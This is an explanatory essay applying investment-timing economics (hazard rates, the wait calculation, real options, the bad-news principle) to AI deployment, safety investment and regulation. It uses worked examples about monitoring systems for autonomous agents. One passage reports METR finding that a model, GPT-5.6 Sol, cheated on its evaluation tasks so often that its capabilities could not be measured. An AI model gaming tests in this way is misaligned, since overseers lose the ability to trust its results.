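# When rapid AI progress makes waiting rational, and what that does to safety investment

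## The decision to act now or wait

When a technology improves quickly, those who buy or build later often get a better product for less money, so waiting can be rational. Since at least the 1980s, economists have worked out when a firm should delay an investment it cannot undo. The same reasoning now applies to decisions about when to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system, fund work on its safety, and regulate it.

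Suppose a developer runs AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, inside the company's network. The developer wants a monitoring system that raises an alarm when an agent misbehaves. Engineers can build it this year for $10 million. Next year better AI will write most of the code, and the same system will cost $2 million. These prices and the later sums in this example are illustrative. Waiting saves $8 million but leaves the agents running unmonitored for a year.

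### Deployment, safety investment and rules

The effect of delay depends on what the decision-maker puts off. A company that delays an AI system also delays any harm the system might do. If it delays a monitoring system instead, it lengthens the time in which harm can occur.

Deployment can mean a developer's release of a model or a customer's decision to build that model into its work. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, analyses the customer's decision. Much of the customer's spending on integration, migration, controls, change management and the redesign of work processes is a sunk cost, meaning it cannot be recovered. A firm that installs too early incurs these costs and may then own a system that gains little from the next generation of models, while a firm that installs too late goes without the work the system would have done. In both cases the loss falls on the firm that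 chose the date, whereas the release of a dangerous model may harm people who had no part in the decision. Tewari's analysis leaves out such harm, as well as competition between firms.

Developers, governments and charitable funders decide on safety investment. Some of the money goes to research into methods for aligning AI systems with human intentions, inspecting them and testing them. The rest goes to safety infrastructure, which consists of durable resources that many systems can use, such as test suites, secure facilities and trained evaluators. Researchers' time and computing time cannot be recovered, and what they produce can quickly become outdated. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, increased the number of tasks in its main test suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By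 8 May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, had reached the top of the scale, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If METR had waited until May, it could have aimed at longer tasks from the start, but its estimates that spring would have been much less precise. When it released the new suite, METR (2026) reported that the upper end of the uncertainty range for one leading model had fallen from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

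Safety work done too early wastes its funder's money, but delaying it too long may harm users and the public far more than the organisation that delayed it.

Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies fix rules, sometimes after developers have settled on a practice among themselves. The political effort of passing a law cannot be recovered, nor can the resources firms put into systems to comply with it. An early rule can burden firms and their customers for no benefit, while a late one leaves the public exposed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes how Anthropic, the company he runs, dealt with this choice. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that serious risks might come but could not tell what form they would take, so a detailed law ran a high risk of imposing pointless requirements and missing the worst dangers. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws,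 which oblige developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now calls for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a release, and worries that policymakers' current steps are at least a year behind the technology. He is an interested party, since the rules would bind Anthropic and its rivals. The difficulty he describes is older than AI and is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

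### The economic vocabulary

A decision is irreversible to the extent that its costs can't be recovered. If the $10 million monitoring system turns out to watch for the wrong things, the developer can't get the money back, which is a reason to wait until more is known. But there is also a reason to act early, because harm can be irreversible too. Once a thief has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no amount of later spending can undo the theft.

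Discounting means valuing a future sum at less than the same sum today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the $2 million the developer would pay next year is worth about $1.9 million now, so waiting saves about $8.1 million.

To set the danger of an unwatched year against that saving, one needs the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability P of at least one catastrophe in the period is then

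P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the agents carry a hazard rate of 0.05 a year for an accident costing $1 billion. Over ten years H is 0.5, and P is 39 per cent. It is less than 50 per cent because the hazard in the later years counts only if the earlier years passed safely. Over a single year H is 0.05 and P is 4.9 per cent, so for small hazards the two numbers almost coincide. The advantage of working with hazards is that they add up across years and across separate dangers, which probabilities do not.

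If the monitoring system halves the hazard rate, it lowers the probability of the accident in the coming year from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent. On a loss of $1 billion, that reduction of 2.4 percentage points is worth $24 million on average. This is about three times what waiting saves, so the developer should build now.

That conclusion holds only if the developer counts the whole loss. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. If customers and the public would bear four fifths of the accident's cost, the developer's own expected saving from building now is only $4.8 million. Because that is less than $8.1 million, the company does better to wait, even with no mistake about the technology or the odds, although building now would leave everyone together about $16 million better off.

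The gap is wider for a public good, which many people can use at once and whose provider cannot easily exclude anyone. A published design for a monitoring system comes close to being one. If four other developers could copy it, its value to the world might rise several times over, while the company that paid for it would benefit no more than before.

### How fast AI is improving

How far the price will fall by next year depends on the pace of progress, and the most widely quoted measure of that pace is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. This length indicates how hard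 the task is, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Metavert reports that METR's fit for the years after 2023 has a doubling time of about 129 days, or sevenfold growth a year. METR published the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

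This number does not directly give the price of a monitoring system. A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most safety work, and at 80 per cent the horizon shrinks to between a quarter and a tenth of its length. For the early Claude Mythos Preview, Metavert gives 17.4 hours at 50 per cent and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. Equal multiples of the horizon also do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

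Cheating can make the measurement unusable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the time horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts were counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR did not endorse either figure.

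The largest omission is work that no program can grade. METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. For the November update, it added some that call for judgment, including one that asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, performance had risen within a year from clearly below METR's bar to borderline for the newest models. Designing evaluations is safety work, so this small test bears more directly on the case for waiting than the headline trend does.

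Models also do worse at ordinary office work than the chart suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI to calculate that, at 80 per cent success, estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks models manage at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight because messy and tidy tasks differ in so many ways, but the direction agrees with METR's and Epoch's own tests. For the developer in the example, the code of a monitoring system may well become five times cheaper in a year, but deciding what the system should watch for may not.

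Progress has also sped up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. In November, METR published a study of Anthropic based on unusual access to the company's internal data. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is right, a forecast of next year's prices based on the trend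 of 2024 and 2025 will be too cautious.

Algorithmic efficiency is the measure of AI progress closest to a price. It tracks how much less computing a developer needs, thanks to better methods, to train a model to a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, with chip prices unchanged, a model that costs $60 million to train today could be matched for $10 million in a year and less than $2 million in two. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that such progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

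The sixfold figure covers only training. The price a customer pays for a finished piece of work also depends on the supplier's margin, the cost of running the model and the number of steps the model takes, so it can fall faster or more slowly. An efficiency figure also does not show whether the cheaper model is reliable or safe. Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text. That record does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as a harmless assistant.

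### What grows during the wait

The progress that makes the monitoring system cheaper also makes the agents more capable, lets the company give them more work, and puts dangerous abilities within reach of more people. The hazard rate will therefore not stay at 0.05.

The developer who bears a fifth of any loss prefers to wait, but that changes if more capable agents double the hazard rate to 0.10. A monitor that halves this rate lowers the year's probability of an accident by 4.6 percentage points. The developer's share of that reduction is worth $9.3 million, more than the $8.1 million that waiting saves, so the company does best to build at once. A second year of waiting would be even worse. The price would already be down to $2 million, so further progress could save at most that much, while the hazard may have doubled again. Such comparisons yield a threshold beyond which a later start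 is no longer worthwhile.

For a firm buying AI, however, Tewari shows that better prospects for future models can make installing today's model less attractive. Leaving aside what the firm learns by using the system, this happens when the chance that adoption will pay next year is greater than the upgrade capture, which is the share of the coming improvement that a system installed now would receive without a new sunk cost. With a 90 per cent chance and an upgrade capture of 30 per cent, every improvement in the outlook strengthens the case for waiting. This result may not hold if a rival could install first and take the firm's customers.

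Fast progress raises both the gain from waiting and the risk that people run in the meantime. Whether to act or wait depends on which of these grows faster and on whether whoever picks the date also bears that risk.

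## The wait calculation: when a later start finishes sooner

In the 1990s, anyone planning a long computation could start at once or wait for a faster machine. Under Moore's law, the computing power that a fixed sum could buy doubled every 18 months. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona argued in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* that a large enough job would finish sooner if it started later. If a calculation would take 40 months on a current machine, a team could wait 25 months, buy a new computer and finish at almost the same time as a team that had started at once. A team that waited for a shorter time before buying would finish before both.

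### The rule

Suppose a job takes C months with today's tools, and the speed of the tools doubles every d months. The team has to keep whatever tools it has on the day it starts. If it waits s months, the time from now until it finishes is

T = s + C·2^(−s/d)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. The saving is greatest at the outset, when it comes to C·ln 2/d months of work per month of waiting (ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693). Waiting pays only if that number exceeds one, which means that

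C > d/ln 2

With a doubling time of 18 months the threshold is 26 months, and with a doubling time of six months it is 8.7. The team should start any shorter job at once. For a longer one, the best time to start comes when another month of waiting would save exactly one month of work:

s* = (d/ln 2)·ln(C·ln 2/d)

From then on the work takes d/ln 2 months, however long it would have taken at first. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, the best plan for a 41.2-month calculation is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which saves three and a quarter months.

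Other scientists soon referred to the result. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on modelling the interiors of stars, cites the 26-month limit when discussing the parallel computer built for its research. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since that computer was completed, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it.

### The incentive trap

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 science fiction story "Far Centaurus", travellers reach Alpha Centauri and find it already full of people who left later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated the best departure date for a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres a second, roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto, the trip takes 12,000 years, according to the blog Centauri Dreams. If the attainable speed doubles every century, the earliest arrival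 comes from waiting about 640 years and then travelling for 144. Kennedy's own figures, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), are 635 and 145. A ship that left 55 years after the best departure date would take only a century, but it would arrive about ten years later than one that left on that date.

Kennedy's "incentive trap" is the danger that nobody ever leaves, because each generation has a reason to stay home as long as it expects a faster ship to overtake it. The calculation addresses this by identifying a date after which every later departure means a later arrival. Kennedy also argues against waiting for a breakthrough, because one large enough to justify the wait is unlikely, and an earlier departure may prove better if the growth rate changes.

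### How long to train a model

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) brought the calculation to AI training runs, the months of computing that produce a model. It considers a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline who wants to do as much computing as possible by that date. Starting early leaves more time, but starting late lets the developer buy better chips. If computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g per year, the best length for the run is 1/g years. This equals the astronomers' threshold because g is ln 2 divided by the doubling time.

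Improvement in chips alone limited training runs to 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms cut the limit to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets as well cut it to six and a half months. The group concluded that developers would rarely train for longer than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them.

In a 2025 update, Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at threefold a year and improvement in chips at 1.35-fold, which limits training runs to 8.6 months. Developers of the largest language models had been lengthening their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027. Epoch AI's later *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, counting better data as well as better algorithms, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold.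 In the same formula, tenfold progress lowers the limit to about 4.6 months, while twofold gives twelve months and fiftyfold about three.

Developers do not use these limits to decide how long to train. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 study of 95 past runs, found none longer than six months. The chips were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing that developers got for their money. AI researchers questioned for the study said hardware progress was too unpredictable to plan around. In reply, an Epoch researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected runs to last no more than about a year.

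### A two-year safety project

In 2024, Ethan Mollick, who builds teaching games at the Wharton School, applied the wait calculation to ordinary projects. His essay *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a game he made with the designer Justin Gary to lead teams through innovation. They were discussing an improved version when OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared. Mollick then wrote instructions that had GPT-4 go through the same process alone, and it produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He concluded that he and Gary could have waited. He advises people planning a project to estimate how long it will take, how much AI will improve in that time, and whether the improvement will save more time than they would lose by waiting.

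Safety work looks like a good candidate for such a delay. Suppose a team plans a set of tests for dangerous behaviour in AI agents. The work would take 24 months with today's tools, and better AI doubles the team's speed every six months. (METR's time horizon has lately doubled faster than that, but it measures the length of tasks, not a team's speed.) The job is much longer than the 8.7-month threshold, so waiting lets the team finish sooner. The best delay is 8.8 months. By then the tools are 2.8 times as fast, the work takes 8.7 months, and the team finishes after 17.5 months instead of 24. The team could even wait 22 months and still finish by month 24.

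This result depends on the team keeping the tools of its first day. A starship's crew has to, because nobody can fit an engine invented after departure. A software team can usually switch to a new model on the day it comes out. If it always works with the best tools available, then by month t it has done (d/ln 2)·(2^(t/d) − 1) months' worth of work at today's speed. Setting this equal to C gives the finishing time:

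t = d·log₂(1 + C·ln 2/d)

In the example, this comes to 11.5 months. Waiting no longer lets the team finish sooner. Even if the team changed tools only once, in month 8.8, it would finish after 14.3 months, three months sooner than with the best delay.

One of Mollick's readers made the same point in a comment on the One Useful Thing essay, arguing that a project under way can adopt each new model and keep its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem. Barnes (2026) goes further in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, suggesting that fast progress may be a reason to start an ambitious project now. A problem that is intractable today may become tractable in a few months, so the project could begin in the hope that more capable agents will help to finish it.

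Some parts of a project, however, are hard to change once it starts. A developer can add newer chips in the middle of a training run, but the training recipe is mostly fixed from the start. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis. If a developer with a growing budget keeps buying better chips during the run and algorithms don't improve, the longest sensible run is 3.6 years. If algorithms do improve but the run can't adopt the improvements, the limit falls to 10.2 months. For a safety team, the equivalent might be a secure facility designed around one kind of hardware, or a long experiment that loses its value if the model under study changes halfway.

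### Where the other assumptions fail

The rule also assumes that tools will keep improving at the same pace. The recent acceleration in AI shortens the doubling time and lowers the threshold for waiting, but trends also end. *Simulations* (2012), which teaches physicists the same rule under the heading "When not to compute", warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, recalls that in the mid-1960s, after years of aircraft getting steadily faster, some people thought commercial space travel was near. Airliners today fly no faster than the Boeing 747 of that era. If progress stopped on the day the safety team began its 8.8-month wait, the team would finish in month 32.8. A single team's decision doesn't affect the pace of progress, though progress could slow if everyone waited.

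Better tools may also speed up only part of the work. Barnes reports that agents write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while a person may need days or weeks to be convinced that the code is right. Suppose that half of the 24-month project is human work like this, which better AI does not speed up. The threshold then applies only to the other 12 months. The best delay shrinks to 2.8 months, and the team finishes after 23.5 months, a gain of two weeks. If the human half can come first, for instance deciding what to test and recruiting experts, the team can start it at once and pick its tools a year later, when they are four times as fast. It then finishes in month 15 without changing tools. This plan does not work for checking, which cannot start until there is something to check.

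A team that waits also misses what it would have learned by doing the work. Mollick calls this a learning trap and says he could not have got an AI to help him build a game if he had not spent years building games himself. A reader of Centauri Dreams described running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later do it in under two hours, but the reader would have learned nothing at the time without writing and testing the code. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka et al., 2026) notes that people also need practice with AI to recognise which tasks a model will speed up and which it will add work to.

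Early effort can also go into things that do not last. In *The wAIt equation*, xendo, an engineer at a large technology company, describes friends who spent all of 2026 building tools to work around the weaknesses of current models and had nothing to show customers at the end. Engineers who just used AI to build their products benefited from each new model and also kept the experience. *Academia x Industry* (2026) similarly advises researchers to work out which AI tools others will build anyway and to spend their own effort on the harder long-term problems. A safety team that followed this advice would start on the threat analysis and the data now and leave the software that connects models to the tests until later.

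A deadline also changes the best time to start. If the safety team must deliver whatever it has after 12 months and cannot change tools once it starts, its best start is 3.3 months from now. It then completes 12.7 months' worth of work at today's speed instead of 12, a small gain. With a deadline 24 months away, the best delay is 15.3 months, and the output more than doubles, from 24 months' worth to 51. But all of the work then falls in the last 8.7 months, so the team can lose most of that output if a developer releases its model early.

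### Finishing soonest and spending least

A team that can upgrade as it goes finishes soonest by starting now, but it may still save money by waiting, because it pays its staff for every month they work and a month's work achieves more later. The table shows the 24-month project at an illustrative cost of $200,000 a month.

| Plan | Finishes in month | Months of paid work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
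| Start now, keep the same tools | 24.0 | 24.0 | $4.8 million |
| Wait 8.8 months, then keep the same tools | 17.5 | 8.7 | $1.7 million |
| Start now, change tools once | 14.3 | 14.3 | $2.9 million |
| Start now, always use the best tools | 11.5 | 11.5 | $2.3 million |
| Wait 8.8 months, then always use the best tools | 14.8 | 6.0 | $1.2 million |

Waiting and then upgrading costs about half as much as starting now and upgrading, but delivers the tests a little over three months later. Waiting even longer would cost still less, so a team that considered only cost would never start.

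The same holds for a project that spends its money on computing instead of salaries. The price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Part of that fall came from competition between suppliers and from cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to exclude both effects and estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of about three each year.

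The value of having the result earlier gives the team a reason to start. The wait calculation leaves out any harm that happens in the meantime, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that waiting to do safety work leaves no protection against the earlier hazards. If the team can always use the best tools, starting at once minimizes the total of spending and harm only if each month of earlier completion is worth at least C·ln 2/d times the team's monthly cost. In the example, that is about 2.8 times $200,000, or about $555,000.

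Suppose the finished tests prevent as much harm as the monitoring system that cut the hazard rate of a $1 billion accident from 0.05 to 0.025 a year. The tests then avert an expected loss of about $2.1 million a month, and the team should start today. A developer that bears only a fifth of the loss counts about $417,000 a month, which is too little to justify starting today. It minimizes its own costs by waiting about two and a half months.

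## Option value: what uncertainty and falling costs add to waiting

A company that can buy a finished safety tool, instead of building one, only has to decide when to pay. Suppose the tool costs I today and its price falls at a steady rate c a year. The interest rate is r, and once installed the tool prevents harm worth b a year. If the company waits one more day, it loses a day's protection, b/365. In return it earns a day's interest on its money, r·I/365, and the price drops by c·I/365. It should buy as soon as the protection is worth at least as much as the savings:

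b ≥ (r + c)·I

If the price of the $10 million monitoring system halves every year, the rate c is ln 2, or 0.69. It exceeds 0.5 because each day's fall is a share of a price that has already dropped. With interest at 5 per cent, r + c is 0.74, so the system is worth buying at once only if it prevents at least $7.4 million of harm a year. At a constant price, $0.5 million a year would be enough.

In the earlier example, the system prevents about $25 million of expected harm a year, so buying it now is best for society. The developer, which bears a fifth of the loss, counts only $5 million of this benefit, so it waits almost seven months, until the price has fallen to $6.7 million. If the danger also doubles every year, the developer waits about three and a half months.

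The rule leaves out the harm the tool will prevent in later years, because the company will own the tool by then whether it buys today or tomorrow. The rule therefore gives the best date to buy but does not show whether the tool is worth buying at all. If the company will retire its agents in a year, a $10 million monitor that prevents $8 million of harm a year passes the test but costs more than the harm it will prevent.

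### Buyers who expect something better

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1976) that firms decide whether to adopt an innovation partly by what they expect to come after it, and that economists had neglected this. A government that pays to speed up innovation in an industry may therefore slow sales of the industry's current products. Weiss (1994) modeled buyers who expect improvements, tested the model on data and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

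Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, considered a firm that faces a series of improvements at unpredictable times. The firm should buy the best technology available once its own equipment lags behind by more than a threshold. It revises its expectations as time passes since the last improvement, so after a long lull it may buy a technology it had earlier passed over. Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998) derived a similar threshold. According to Tewari's summary, Grenadier and Weiss (1997) added that what a firm learns from adopting one innovation affects its later choices.

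Balcer and Lippman also claimed that the threshold rises when technology changes faster, which would make firms keep older equipment when progress is rapid. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof. The basic threshold result still holds. It matters for safety because a developer with no monitoring lags much further behind than one with last year's system, and so has more reason to buy now, even if both expect the same improvements.

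### When the benefit is uncertain

Uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile even if the cost of investing never falls. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 per cent interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected net gain of $300.

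If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen, which happens half the time. It then pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650. Otherwise, it keeps its money. This plan is worth $386 in today's money. The extra $86 over building now is the option value, the gain from keeping the decision open until the firm knows more.

The gain arises because the firm cannot recover the $800 once it builds, but can still build later if it waits. If a rival would take the market in the meantime, the firm loses that chance to build later. Waiting also loses its advantage if the factory costs less than $642 or if the chance of a price rise is above 88 per cent. Hedging against a fall in the price would not change the decision, because the firm benefits from being able to decline a bad investment, and a hedge does not provide that ability.

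Information usually arrives little by little, not on a single date. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, treated the opportunity to invest as a real option: a right, without the obligation, to invest later, which one can value by the methods used for financial options. The present value V of the project's benefits moves up and down at random, while the cost I stays fixed. The firm should invest when V reaches

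V* = β/(β − 1)·I

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook made this threshold standard. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. The payout rate δ is the project's yearly benefit as a share of V, which the firm gives up while it waits. When r and δ are both 4 per cent, the formula simplifies to β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20 per cent, roughly the stock market's, β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm invests. At 40 per cent, β is 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

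A payout of 4 per cent suits an asset that lasts for decades. A monitor for today's AI agents may deliver half its remaining value each year, because new agents soon replace the ones it can watch. Its cost may also be falling. McDonald and Siegel show that when the cost changes, the decision to invest depends only on the ratio of V to I. If the cost falls steadily at rate c, r + c replaces r in the formula for β. The table gives the resulting thresholds at 4 per cent interest, as multiples of the cost.

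| Payout rate | Price of the tool | No volatility | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Constant | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 4% | Halves every year | 18.3 | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| 50% | Constant | 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| 50% | Halves every year | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.82 |

Where the price halves, the column without volatility gives the rule b ≥ (r + c)·I again, since b equals δV. For a long-lived tool with a falling price, the case for waiting is already overwhelming, and uncertainty adds little to it. For a short-lived tool, the effects of uncertainty and a falling price are both modest, because a buyer who waits misses much of the tool's benefit. At a payout of 50 per cent, the monitor that prevents $25 million of harm a year is worth $50 million, five times its price, which is above every threshold for short-lived tools. The developer that counts only $5 million of that harm a year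 values the monitor at $10 million and waits if the price is falling.

A chance that the opportunity will disappear also lowers the threshold, because in McDonald and Siegel's model it acts like a higher interest rate. With interest at 4 per cent, volatility at 20 per cent and no expected growth in V, adding a hazard rate of 0.05 a year that V drops to zero reduces the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.6 times the cost.

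These figures show the direction and approximate size of the effect, but they are too rough to base a budget on. The method borrowed from finance needs a traded asset whose price moves with V, and nobody trades one for an AI monitoring system. Pindyck notes that without such an asset, no theory determines the right discount rate.

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) is an early attempt to apply real options to AI. In its model, a developer spends a constant sum each year on research towards a system with general abilities, and can at any time launch what it has. The profit from a launch changes in sudden jumps. Breakthroughs, such as those in deep learning in 2006, raise it, and backlashes lower it, as when the 1973 Lighthill Report ended a phase of AI investment in Britain. The developer launches once the profit crosses a threshold, which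 again contains the factor β/(β − 1).

More frequent jumps can bring the launch forward or push it back, depending on whether the good ones outweigh the bad. If prospects after launch are good enough, the developer may release an early prototype despite its safety risks. Gries and Naudé conclude, without estimating any of the model's quantities, that such research is too slow and expensive for most private firms, which leaves it to governments and a few very large companies. The model also raises the threshold by subtracting past research spending from the value of a launch, even though the developer cannot recover that money by waiting.

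### The bad-news principle

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argued that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that investing now will prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. For the widget factory, a year's delay loses $100 of sales but saves $73 of interest, so it costs $27. There is a one-half chance that investing now is a mistake, in which case the firm would have paid $800 for a factory worth $550. That $250 loss is $227 in today's money, so the expected loss is $114. This exceeds the cost of delay by $86, the same option value as before.

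How good the good outcome is doesn't affect this comparison. Suppose the price might rise to $200 instead of $150. Building now is then worth $550 and waiting is worth $636, so the difference is still $86. But if the low price is $70 instead of $50, building now is worth $14 more than waiting. Economists call this the bad-news principle. For a given current return, only the severity of possible bad news affects the decision to invest now.

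The reason, Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, is that a firm collects the profits of the good outcome whether it invested early or waited for the good news. Waiting changes only the profit it earns in the meantime and the present value of the cost, which are the two sides of b ≥ (r + c)·I. Maoz concludes that a regulation that reduces only very high profits need not delay investment, even though it makes the project less valuable.

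Bernanke adds that uncertainty gives no reason to wait if nobody expects it to shrink soon. A developer that postpones a safety measure because the risks are unclear should therefore be able to name what it will learn by waiting. Bernanke wanted to explain slumps, in which many firms hold back at once until they understand what some event means. Something similar may have happened with AI. Gandhi and colleagues (2026), whose work Tewari cites, found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used assistant launched in late 2022. They interpreted this as a response to uncertainty and the option to wait.

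### Money that is gone and harm that stays

When a safety measure turns out to be a bad purchase, the reason is often that the danger was smaller than feared. That is good news for everyone else, but the buyer can't get the money back. A measure may also become obsolete when developers change how their systems work.

Irreversible harm weighs against these reasons to wait, a point that Arrow and Fisher and, separately, Henry made in 1974 in work on the environment. McDonald and Siegel illustrate it with a canal through Everglades National Park. A government can build the canal later but cannot restore the park's ecology after building it, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a margin. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to copy resembles building the canal, so option value favours delaying the release. Installing a safeguard resembles protecting the park, except that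 the safeguard has a sunk cost of its own.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs the two irreversibilities against each other. In his example, a policy that costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 per cent of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. After ten years the annual damage per ton will be either $10 or $30, with equal chances. At 4 per cent interest the policy would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so it should be adopted at once under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

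Waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage proves to be $30 is still better by $87 million. Society pays for the policy later, and half the time not at all, which saves $1,330 million on average, but waiting also causes $1,243 million of extra damage. Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result, as the table shows (in millions of dollars).

| Version of the example | Extra cost of acting now | Extra damage prevented | Better choice |
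|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,330 | 1,243 | Wait, by 87 |
| Each ton does 15% more damage | 1,330 | 1,430 | Act, by 100 |
| Pollution disappears half as fast | 1,330 | 1,492 | Act, by 162 |
| Damage turns out to be $0 or $40 a ton | 1,330 | 824 | Wait, by 506 |
| Society can recover 90% of the cost | 726 | 824 | Act, by 98 |

The row for 15 per cent more damage applies Pindyck's formula to a new case, and the other rows are Pindyck's own. An increase of 7 per cent is enough to make acting early the better choice. Making the policy reversible also favours acting early, because society can drop it if the damage proves small.

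The row with damage of $0 or $40 illustrates the bad-news principle. The worst outcome is worse and the average damage is unchanged, yet the case for waiting is stronger because the low outcome, in which society would regret having paid, has dropped to zero.

The worst case still matters under this principle, and it matters more when the harm done during the wait is more permanent. If the high outcome in Pindyck's model rises from $30 to $36, while today's damage and the low outcome stay the same, acting at once becomes the better choice. This is because roughly three quarters of the damage from the first ten years' emissions comes after the tenth year, when each remaining ton now does more harm on average than in the original example. The widget factory example lacks this effect because a year without widgets leaves nothing behind that gets worse later.

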